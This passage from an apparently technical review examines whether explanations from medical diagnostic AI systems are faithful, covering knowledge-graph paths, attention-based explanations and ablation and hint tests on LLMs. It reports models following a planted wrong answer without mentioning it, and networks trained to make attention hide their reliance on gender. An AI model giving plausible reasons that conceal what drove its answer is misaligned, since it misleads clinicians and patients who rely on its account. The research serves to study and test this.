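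In DocCHA's example, a 27-month-old child has had a fever for two days. The graph leads from repeated fever to a viral rather than bacterial infection, and then to a viral infection of the upper airways. Its supporting points include that the child has no cough, has had no blood test, and is taking cefixime, an antibiotic. The diagnosis may well be right, but the lack of a cough is hardly evidence for an airway infection, and a blood test that hasn't been done provides no evidence about the child's illness.

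The arrows are also confusing. The instructions define A → B as "A leads to B", but the arrows run from symptom to disease, and a fever is evidence of an infection rather than its cause. In IADDx the arrows run from disease to symptom, so a clinician who used both systems would have to read the same arrow in opposite ways.

DocCHA does check what it has written. It calculates a confidence score from three parts:

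C = 0.4 × coherence + 0.3 × database support + 0.3 × entailment

Coherence measures how well the statements follow one another as text. Database support is the share of links that also appear in medical databases such as UMLS, a large collection of medical terms and their relations. Entailment is another model's estimate of whether each link follows from the evidence. If the score is too low, DocCHA picks the weakest link and asks the patient about it. For instance, if the model linked the child's fever to contact with a sick sibling whom nobody had mentioned, DocCHA could ask whether anyone else at home was ill.

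Using a weak link to choose a question is a good idea because the path then helps guide the consultation. But the weights favour smooth text, so a graph whose links appear in no database could still score 0.7 if it got full marks for coherence and entailment.

Liu and colleagues tested DocCHA on 100 online consultations about common childhood illnesses and 120 from a broader collection. With GPT-4o as its language model, it was 95.86% accurate on the first set and 94.14% on the second. Without the causal graph, accuracy was 94.29% and 92.67%. Each difference amounts to fewer than two patients. The complete system also asked slightly more questions, so the small gain may not come from the graph itself.

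### Checking a written path against a graph

While DocCHA checks links one at a time, *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares whole paths to help developers find recurring mistakes in a language model's medical reasoning. In the study, GPT-5-mini answered 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and wrote a path of entities with each answer. It chose the right diagnosis in 81.5% of cases.

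VeriLLMed builds a reference path from a knowledge graph that combines 18 biomedical data sources. It finds the shortest chains of links from each disease and symptom mentioned in the question to the correct diagnosis. A language model then removes chains that are irrelevant to the case. Because the method requires the correct diagnosis, it works for exam questions and closed cases but cannot check the path for a patient who is still waiting for a diagnosis.

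VeriLLMed looks for three kinds of error:

- A missing error occurs when the model's path omits an entity in the reference path that leads to the correct diagnosis and does not lead to the model's wrong one.
- A relation error occurs when the model steps from one entity to another and the graph offers no route between them.
- A branch error occurs when the model steps from an entity that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that cannot.

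One developer used the tool to examine missing errors and found a cluster around fever, where GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 75.8%. When the model was wrong, it had mostly diagnosed an infection, while the correct diagnosis was more often an inflammatory disease caused by the immune system. The model often failed to combine the fever with other findings that pointed away from an infection. The same pattern appeared with abdominal pain and headache, which are also nonspecific symptoms.

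Another developer found many relation errors around itching. GPT-5-mini tended to move from itching to skin disorders and infections, while the reference paths led to autoimmune diseases and chronic diseases of other organs. This pattern is a useful warning, because itching can be a sign of liver or kidney disease. But some of these errors may be faults in the graph. Many skin disorders do cause itching, and a relation error means that the graph has no path of any length between the two entities.

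Both developers then added a few worked examples of the neglected diagnoses to the model's instructions. In the fever experiment, all eight wrong answers that fitted the pattern became correct, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. In the itching experiment, it rose to 85.5%. The increase in the fever experiment corresponds to about 15 questions, nearly twice the eight that the developer was trying to fix. Either the examples helped more widely or the model's answers vary between runs. Another run with unrelated examples would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Xiang and colleagues present the two experiments as illustrations and say that they are not controlled studies.

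The check can also pass a path that makes no medical sense, because VeriLLMed lets routes run in both directions along links between diseases and symptoms. If the graph lists headache as a symptom of both migraine and malaria, a route runs from migraine through headache to malaria, so the check would find no relation error in a model's reasoning from migraine to malaria.

### What a path can prove

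A path is medically correct if its links are true and apply to the patient. A knowledge graph can help establish whether the links are true, but not whether they apply, because it contains only general statements, such as that reflux disease causes acid reflux. In the path for the patient with stomach pain, that link is true but does not apply, so it does not support the diagnosis.

The errors in *Think Like a Doctor* show that general knowledge often fits individual patients badly. Won and colleagues sorted 162 consultations in which none of the system's diagnoses was right. In 40 of them, the patient's description was vague or differed from the textbook. One patient with appendicitis reported pain in the upper part of the stomach. The textbook location is the lower right of the abdomen, so the graph led the system to suggest gallbladder disease instead. In another 33 cases, the system confused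 acute and chronic forms of disease. A link that records only that a disease has a symptom cannot distinguish them, because it omits how long the symptom lasts and how quickly it began. In older patients, a fall or sudden confusion can be the first sign of an infection, but the system often interpreted it as a sign of a neurological disease.

A link can also be outdated or missing. The graph can lack whole diseases too, which is easier to measure. About 26% of the emergency patients with a diagnosable disease had one that was not in the textbook graph. In a test with 98 such patients, the system never gave the right diagnosis, because it could choose only from the 338 diseases in the graph. It could still have produced a path of true links to a wrong disease for each patient.

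Won and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added "Other" as a possible answer, the system included it among its top four for 89.8% of these patients, which warns the physician that the graph may not cover the case. But for diseases already in the graph, the share the system named first fell from 25.0% to 12.2%. The other remedy was to expand the graph to 528 diseases. This hardly affected performance on the original diseases, but the system found only 19.4% of the new ones. Many of the new diseases, such as a blood clot in a deep vein, cannot be diagnosed without a scan or a laboratory test.

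A very large graph has fewer gaps, but each path in it is weaker evidence for a diagnosis. PrimeKG has about 130,000 nodes and 4 million links. Every link has two ends, so the average node has 2 × 4,000,000 / 130,000, or about 60, neighbours. If each neighbour led to 60 new nodes, two steps would reach 3,600 nodes and three steps 216,000, more than the graph contains. In practice, neighbourhoods overlap and some nodes have far more links than others, so three steps will not reach every node, but a few steps reach most of them. A search would probably find short paths from the example patient's burning to reflux, to heart disease, and to many diseases no doctor would consider.

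A path is therefore evidence for a disease only if most other diseases lack one that is equally short. This also affects Zhou and colleagues' score. In the worked example, the disease with distances of 1, 1 and 3 received 2 points for its direct links and 0.33 for the three-link path. If nearly every disease lies within three links of nearly every symptom, almost any other disease would have received that 0.33 too. Showing physicians how many other diseases have a path of the same length would let them judge how strong the evidence is.

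Developers who favour graphs can reasonably reply that a good graph labels its links by type, so a search can follow "disease has symptom" links and ignore a chain that passes through a shared gene or medicine. Won and colleagues' graph takes this furthest. It has only three types of link, and its nodes have between four and five neighbours on average, so a direct link in it is much more informative than a three-step path in PrimeKG. The trade-off is that it does not cover the quarter of patients whose diseases it leaves out.

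Experts can also review links and record when they did so. DiagLink triggers a review when a candidate disease is missing from the graph, when no earlier case has used the part of the graph around it, or when the last review is too old. A language model drafts a description of the disease, including typical symptoms, warning signs and treatments. An expert corrects the draft, and the system converts the approved text into links. The expert can then delete, rename or add links. A physician can point to an item in the graph and see who reviewed it and when.

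This is a sensible way to maintain a graph with about 17,000 diseases, since nobody could review them all at once, but it has weak points. When GPT-4.1 proposes a disease that the graph lacks, a language model also writes the first draft of that disease's links. The expert is then the only independent check on a path that would otherwise just present the model's own output as a diagram. The system also automatically discards new links that closely resemble existing ones. A correction may differ from the outdated statement by a single word, so this filter could remove it unless the expert notices and edits the old link by hand.

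Types, reviewers and dates help a physician decide whether a link is true. To see whether it applies to the patient, the physician has to go back to what the patient said. DiagLink makes this easier by highlighting the same entity in the patient's history, the graph and the written reasoning.

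## Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Every link in a diagnosis path can be true and apply to the patient even if the chatbot didn't use that path to reach its diagnosis. A physician who reads such a path learns nothing about why the chatbot suggested reflux.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Both differ from medical correctness and from accuracy, which describes the diagnosis rather than the explanation.

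Suppose the chatbot suspected reflux in the patient with upper abdominal pain partly because it counted acid reflux as a symptom, although the patient had not noticed any. An explanation that names acid reflux would be faithful but medically incorrect, and it would be useful because the patient could point out the mistake. An explanation that mentions only the burning would be medically correct and probably more convincing, but it would hide the error.

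### Four combinations

The diagnostic system that Liu, Cheng and colleagues built in 2022 raised the probability of pneumonia when it received the finding of crackling sounds in the lungs. An explanation that shows this step is faithful because the system did that calculation, and plausible because doctors regard such sounds as typical of pneumonia.

A faithful explanation can also look odd. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a neural network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word describes the X-ray machine, not the patient. An explanation that highlighted it would make no medical sense, but it would correctly show what the network used.

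An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a model estimates the risk of Alzheimer's dementia for a patient with mild memory problems, without a brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. A report on the patient says that the scan would not change the estimate, and a doctor has no reason to doubt this. But when someone adds the scan result, the estimate changes considerably. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) found that language models often made this kind of mistake. Their statements about whether a missing test would matter were right only 27% to 41% of the time, until Kamalov added a step that checked them against the risk model.

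An explanation that is neither faithful nor plausible might highlight "hello" and "doctor" in a patient's message when the chatbot had relied on "burning". It would probably do little harm, since nobody would believe it. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst kind. In their example, a judge reads a convincing explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

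### Why a doctor's approval is not a test of faithfulness

Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, because they compare it with how they would have reasoned, and the model may have reasoned differently. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. In the X-ray example, most doctors would prefer an explanation that highlighted the lungs to one that highlighted "portable", so a developer who kept the explanation doctors liked best would discard the faithful one.

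Comparing an explanation with one written by experts has the same weakness, because the experts describe how the system should have reasoned. For instance, checking a language model's diagnosis path against VeriLLMed's reference paths can reveal medical errors, but it can't show whether the model followed the path it gave.

Explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations, reject the others, and make better decisions. Yet every explanation would be false, because the highlighted items had nothing to do with the answer. An experiment in which doctors catch more errors with explanations than without them can therefore show that the explanations help, but not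 that they are faithful.

Testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing how the system responds. Kamalov used the records of 307 people who had taken all the relevant tests. He hid up to four costly types of data, had the model make a prediction and the language models explain it, and then restored the hidden results. If a report said that a scan would change the prediction, he could check whether it did.

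### How faithful, and to which output

An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case in which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to label explanations strictly "faithful" or "not faithful". They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. For example, a chatbot's explanations might be reliable for stomach complaints but unreliable for chest pain, which would be useful for a clinic to know.

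There are two ways to measure how faithful an explanation is. One removes the parts of the input that the explanation calls important and records how much the output changes. The other keeps only those parts and makes the same comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives reflux a probability of 85% and its explanation highlights "burning" and "at night". If the probability falls to 40% without those words and stays at 75% when only those words remain, the explanation has captured most of what affected the diagnosis. If it falls only to 80% without them, the highlighted words hardly mattered.

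How faithful an explanation is also depends on which output it is meant to explain. IADDx's path could be faithful to its list of diseases but not to its reply, which comes from a separate model. Labelling the path "why the chatbot gave this advice" would then overstate what it explains.

A related difficulty is that Kamalov's risk model needs a value for every test, so it fills in missing ones, for example with an average. Across five ways of handling the gaps, the explanations gave 12% to 23% of the credit to tests the patient had never had. Kamalov counts this as unfaithful because a missing test gives no information about the patient. But the model did use the filled-in value, so the credit may describe the calculation correctly. The explanation is misleading because it presents that value as a finding. It would be faithful to say "We had no scan, and the average value we used instead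 raised the estimate", although few doctors would find that reassuring.

### The case for IADDx's path

Xu and colleagues write that the second stage of IADDx provides a "faithful and plausible" interpretation in the form of entities on the graph. Both the wording and the design come from Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, describes an image classifier that bases its decision on named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing.

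The claim has a real mathematical basis. IADDx computes the score of disease j from the attention weights A, the entities' information V and the output grid O. Multiplying the grids out gives a sum over findings i and entities k, which one can reorder:

score of disease j = Σᵢ [AVO]ᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ Aᵢₖ [VO]ₖⱼ = Σₖ aₖ bₖⱼ

Here aₖ = Σᵢ Aᵢₖ is the total attention from the patient's findings to entity k, and bₖⱼ = [VO]ₖⱼ is how much one unit of attention to entity k adds to the score of disease j. Reordering works because bₖⱼ is the same for every finding.

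So the score is a sum with one term per entity, and entity k contributes exactly aₖ × bₖⱼ to the score of disease j. The disease's probability rises whenever this sum rises. A developer can therefore calculate how much "burning behind the breastbone" added to the score of reflux esophagitis, without a second model to estimate it. Few neural networks allow this, because most process the result of attention through many further steps.

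Rigotti and colleagues also prove that setting a concept's attention to zero always lowers the probability of the class that the concept favours most strongly. Their proof assumes that the class probabilities add up to 1. IADDx computes each disease's probability separately, so the proof does not apply to it unchanged. Still, removing a positive contribution from the sum in IADDx lowers the disease's probability, and removing a negative one raises it.

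### The case against it

Xu and colleagues build the path in IADDx from the entities with high attention weights. The attention weight is only one of the two factors in each of these contributions, which IADDx does not display.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "acid reflux" has an attention weight of 0.7 and "burning behind the breastbone" a weight of 0.3, and that their values for reflux esophagitis are 0.2 and 2.0:

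| Entity | Attention | Value | Contribution | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 65% |
| Burning behind the breastbone | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 53% |

The contributions add up to 0.74, which corresponds to a probability of 68%. Removing the contribution of acid reflux would hardly change the probability, while removing that of the burning would lower it by 15 percentage points. A path based on attention would still put acid reflux first. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes the same point about language models in general, that looking at the attention weights alone ignores the size of what they multiply.

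Attention also cannot explain why one disease scores higher than another. In the formula, aₖ has no index for the disease, so an entity receives the same attention for every disease and only its value differs. If acid reflux had a value of −0.5 for bile reflux gastritis, its attention of 0.7 would contribute −0.35, which counts against that disease. A reader of the path would see "acid reflux" for both diseases and take it as support. Rudin criticises image heat maps for a similar reason. In one example, the map meant to explain why a picture shows a husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it shows a flute.

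The formula also limits how IADDx can use a patient's denial of a symptom. Once IADDx has chosen which part of the graph to use, the patient's findings affect the score only through the attention weights, which are never negative. A denial of acid reflux can therefore shift attention to other entities, but it can't turn "acid reflux" from evidence for a disease into evidence against it. A reader who sees a symptom in a path can't tell from that alone whether the patient has it.

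Displaying the contributions would solve the first two problems. IADDx already computes all the numbers needed, and each disease on the list would get its own explanation. The sum of the contributions would be exact, but the names attached to them could still mislead, because IADDx mixes each entity with its neighbours in the graph. A large contribution from "stomach" may come from one of the stomach's diseases.

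The training target for attention makes the path more plausible but weaker as evidence, because a sensible-looking path may partly reflect what the developers wanted to see.

The graph ablation can't establish whether a given path affected a diagnosis. Replacing the graph and its attention with a simple classifier lowered disease F1 by less than a point on both datasets, so the graph adds little accuracy on average. But this compares two different classifiers. One model can rely on a path even if another does nearly as well without it, and in the complete version of IADDx, information reaches a disease's score only through the entities. An average can also hide large changes for individual patients that cancel out. Testing whether a path mattered would require keeping the trained classifier, setting the contributions of the entities on that path to zero, and checking whether the disease drops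 off that patient's list.

The claim that the paths are plausible also lacks direct evidence, because nobody asked the physicians in the evaluation, or any patient, whether the paths were convincing.

IADDx's path is probably best described as a record of where the classifier directed its attention. It gives real information about how the disease list was calculated, but it does not rank reasons, and it is at most an indirect explanation of the reply.

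### The dispute over attention

Before IADDx, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains the predictions of recurrent networks, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word. The tasks included telling positive film reviews from negative ones and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries.

They first compared each word's attention weight with how sensitive the prediction was to that word. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the agreement for diabetes was only about 0.4. It rose to 0.75 in a simpler network that did not mix words with their neighbours before applying attention. This suggests that the mixing causes much of the mismatch, because the numbers for each word then also describe the words around it. IADDx's graph stage carries a similar risk.

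Jain and Wallace then kept a trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left its prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original attention was on "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when the attention was moved to "was". They argued that if either pattern leads to the same result, it is misleading to show one of them as the reason. Diabetes was a partial exception. When the network had predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

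Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers one explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false. They also objected that no trained network had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A computer search had adjusted the weights separately for each text, independently of the parts of the network that normally calculate them.

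In their own tests, they first checked whether the network needed attention at all. They gave every word the same weight and measured the F1 score, which reaches 1 for perfect predictions. For sorting news articles, the score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news tasks. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter there.

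Next, they trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the originals with attention weights as different as possible. The networks managed this, though their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights evidently held some information about which words matter. For telling acute from chronic anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

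The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace concede that a real network might never produce their alternative attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives exist and that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful.

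IADDx is open to the same objection. Its 50 disease probabilities fix only 50 sums, while the graph for a single patient contains the 50 diseases plus their organs, body systems and symptoms. The graph therefore has more attention weights than sums, so other attention patterns must give exactly the same probabilities. Wiegreffe and Pinter could answer that IADDx did not produce those patterns. That is a good defence of the path as a record of attention, but it does not show that the most attended entities are the most important.

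Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how unfaithful a plausible explanation can be. They trained a network to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data they had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. Words such as "she" and "Mr." initially received 51.4% of the attention. When the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for attention to these words, that share fell to 1.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 96%. Without access to gender words, the network reached only 93.8%, so the retrained version was apparently still using them. One way the networks compensated for the penalty was to make the numbers for the penalised words larger, since a word with a hundredth of the attention contributes as much as before if its numbers are a hundred times larger. People who saw the manipulated attention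 tended to believe that gender played no role.

Xu and colleagues had no such intention, but their training also penalizes attention that doesn't match a target. In one of Rigotti and colleagues' image tests, strengthening this kind of penalty cut the mismatch between attention and the desired explanation by three-quarters, while accuracy began and ended at 61.2%. A developer can thus make attention look much more sensible without changing the classifier's accuracy, so a reader who sees good reasons in the display can't infer from them that the diagnosis is sound.

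Developers still use attention as an explanation, and sometimes check whether the highlighted text affected the prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and displays the sentences that received the most attention. Its developers then remove those sentences and see whether the predictions change. The same check would be easy to run on a diagnostic chatbot, and could also compare different ways of choosing the sentences. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises removal tests by Serrano and Smith, in which attention weights combined with a measure of sensitivity identified the decisive words better than attention alone.

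### Models that are interpretable by design

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid the problem by replacing opaque models with ones whose own calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few points. Doctors have used hand-made scores of this kind for decades. She objects that a second model built to explain an opaque one must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which one. Even if they always agreed, the second model could be reaching the same answers from different information.

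Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%, and understanding the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that a simple one is among them.

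The objection is stronger, however, when the input is a conversation with a patient rather than a table. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) favours interpretable designs but acknowledges that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex data. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious. Rudin's rule lists also require someone to decide in advance which items matter, and patients do not describe their symptoms in those terms.

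Language models can also be interpretable by design, not only systems built on rules and scores. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) inserted a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, just before the step that chooses the next word. The contributions to each word's score add up exactly, as the entities' contributions do in IADDx. The model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with model size.

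This weakens the objection considerably, though the comparison was only with other small models, not the strongest available. Part of the calculation also remains unexplained, because an ordinary neural network still determines which concepts are present in the text, and part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. If such a model wrote "see a doctor today" because the concept "heart attack" was active, a clinician could see that the concept had contributed, but not necessarily why the network had detected it in the patient's words. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim, and note that people once said the same of attention.

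A developer can also combine the two approaches, as in MoBayes, where a language model turns the patient's words into findings and a separate statistical program makes the diagnosis. The program's log is faithful to everything the program does, but readers can't tell from it whether the language model misunderstood the patient. MoBayes outperformed its competitors on cases whose symptom statistics its database covered well, but did worse than the best of them on cases from medical exams. Its performance therefore seems to depend less on the transparency of the calculation than on how well the database fits the patients.

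## Tests of whether stated reasons drive a medical model's answer

Outsiders can't inspect the calculations of most commercial language models, but they can change a model's input and see whether its answer changes. Medical researchers have run two kinds of test this way.

In an ablation test, researchers delete a finding that a chatbot cited, such as the burning feeling reported by the patient with upper abdominal pain, and check whether the diagnosis changes. A hint test checks whether a model's explanation leaves out something that affected its answer. Researchers add a cue that gives no medical reason for a diagnosis, such as a line stating that the answer is gallstones. If the chatbot switches to gallstones but cites only the location of the pain, its explanation omits what caused the switch.

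### Removing findings from exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, most of which describe a patient. All three companies have since released newer models.

In the ablation test, a model answered a question and gave up to five reasons, each quoting a phrase from the question. The researchers then blacked out one phrase at a time and asked again. On average, this changed the answer for 10% of GPT-5's reasons, 11% of Gemini's and 12% of Claude's. They conclude that the written reasons often do not drive the answer.

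This test can mislead when the blacked-out information also appears elsewhere in the case. In one of the researchers' own examples, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that the boy had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. The model lost almost no information, so even if its answer stayed the same, the infections could still have influenced it.

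The test also removes text from the question rather than from the model's reasoning, so the model reasons again about a shorter question. This can show that an answer depends on a cited finding, but not whether writing out the reasons helped produce the answer.

All three models were less accurate overall without the phrases they had cited. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and from 86% to 78% for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues add that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the stated reasons had little to do with the answers, but this compares rates from groups of very different sizes. For GPT-5, a removal corrected 31% of the wrong answers and made 5% of the right ones wrong. GPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so about 2.5 answers improved (8 × 0.31) and 4.6 got worse (92 × 0.05).

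Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 MedQA questions and six models, most of them small and none among the strongest available today. Each model named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed after 23.3% of the removals. The share was 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong.

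| Model | Removals that changed the answer | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Repeat runs that gave an unusual answer, with nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 23% | 35% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 30% | 52% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 41% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 21% | 36% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 25% | 32% | 27% |

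Bolla and colleagues call the gap between right and wrong answers a "correctness paradox". They suspect that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and add plausible clinical reasons afterwards. Two simpler explanations could account for much of the gap.

### When several findings would each be enough

Suppose a model diagnoses reflux at three points or more and gives two points each for burning, discomfort at night and a feeling "almost like acid reflux". A patient with all three findings scores six, and removing any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stays the same. An ablation test that removes one finding at a time would count none of the three as having an effect, although the model used them all and an explanation listing them would be faithful. The test would have to remove at least two at once to change the answer.

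Exam questions often include several clues to the same disease. The more the clues agree, the easier the question is and the less any single clue matters. This alone would make removing a clue less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. The results fit this explanation. Removals changed MiniMax's answers 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38% of the time on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

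Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the same objection to Afolabi's test, which cannot distinguish an unnecessary reason from a redundant one. Both studies also recorded only the chosen option. If removing a finding cut the model's probability for reflux from 95% to 55%, reflux would still be the answer and the test would show no effect. Researchers could do better by removing findings in groups and, where a model's probabilities are available, measuring how much they change.

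### When answers change by themselves

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times without removing anything, and the last column of the table shows how often a run differed from the model's most common answer. OpenBioLLM's answer differed in 27% of runs, and removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, so the removals may have had no effect. MedGemma's answer differed in 4% of runs and changed in 23% of removals, so removing concepts probably did affect it. The comparison is rough because it assumes that each model's first answer was its usual one and that both tests involved the same amount of randomness.

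Chance could also partly explain the gap between right and wrong answers. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question tends to answer inconsistently and is often wrong, so its answer may change when the same question is asked again. In line with this, the less consistently a model answered a question, the more often a removal changed its answer (a rank correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues instead take this correlation as a sign that consistent answers come from stable shortcuts. Repeating each removal several times and comparing the results with repeats of the full question would help to tell these explanations apart.

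Their worked example raises a further doubt. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, and the mother took lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause low parathyroid hormone (PTH), and chose the option "Low PTH". The researchers counted three of the five concepts it cited as having changed the answer: the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism.

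Only the heart defect appears in the printed case description. DiGeorge syndrome appears nowhere in the question, so there was nothing to remove, and a changed answer would have been due to chance. Hypoparathyroidism appears only as the option "Low PTH", and deleting that option would have forced the model to choose another, whatever its reasons. The example's score of three in five should therefore be one in five at most. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer for one of three rewordings of this question, so its answer was already unstable.

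A reason the model used can look unused when other findings support the same answer, and an unused reason can look used by chance, so neither 10% nor 23% is a good estimate of the share of stated reasons that the model used. The practical warning for clinicians from both studies is that removing a cited finding that turns out to be wrong will usually leave the chatbot's answer unchanged. This may be sensible, if the other findings are enough for the diagnosis, or it may mean that the model never used the finding.

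A second chatbot is also a weak check on the stated reasons. In Bolla and colleagues' study, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of the mismatch is probably due to wording, since one model may write "cardiac anomalies" where another names the defect.

### Telling a model the answer

For the hint test, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a certain option was correct. When the hint was right, the models scored 99% to 100%. When it was wrong, they usually followed it:

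| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

This result is much less likely to be due to chance. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, and the explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini did not mention the line in the prompt that caused the change. A physician who read only such an explanation could not have known that the answer came from that line.

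The count of mentions is a minimum, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "the hint suggests" and could have missed indirect references. They excluded phrases such as "despite the hint", and their manual checks found no mistakes. They also asked for explanations of only two to four sentences, which left little room to mention everything that influenced the answer.

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so mentioning it did not make its answers safer. A mention can still help readers, who can then ask whether the hint deserves trust.

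Afolabi and colleagues tested only flat statements such as "the correct answer is B". It is unsurprising that a model accepts these, and patients do not write them. Patients might write that a relative had the same pain and it was gallstones, or that another doctor has already diagnosed reflux. The figures may not hold for such remarks.

A subtler cue rarely misled the models. The researchers showed them three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question in which it was not. The models wrongly picked B only 1% to 2% of the time. Older models were more susceptible. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which a similar arrangement cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

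In this test, Gemini got 80% of the questions right when the correct answer was B and 97% when it was elsewhere, the opposite of a preference for B. Changing only the order of the options therefore switched at least 17 of its 100 answers between right and wrong, while blacking out a cited phrase had changed just 11%.

### Whether similar cases get similar reasoning

A hospital that can't test every explanation might check a few and assume that the model reasons in much the same way in similar cases. Patel (2026) tested this assumption in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, worked through 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three sets of instructions, producing 750 pieces of written reasoning. GPT-5.4 then turned each piece into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or counted against.

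The graphs of two similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.472 for two dissimilar cases. The measure can detect similarity, since two graphs that GPT-5.4 extracted from the same text scored 0.825. But about 89% of the typical score came from the shape of the graphs, such as how often findings supported diagnoses, and this hardly differs between a heart case and a lung case.

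Patel therefore also compared only the findings and diagnoses that the graphs named. The overlap was close to zero for both groups, though slightly greater for similar cases (0.002 versus 0.0006). This measure is unreliable, since two graphs of the same text scored only 0.43.

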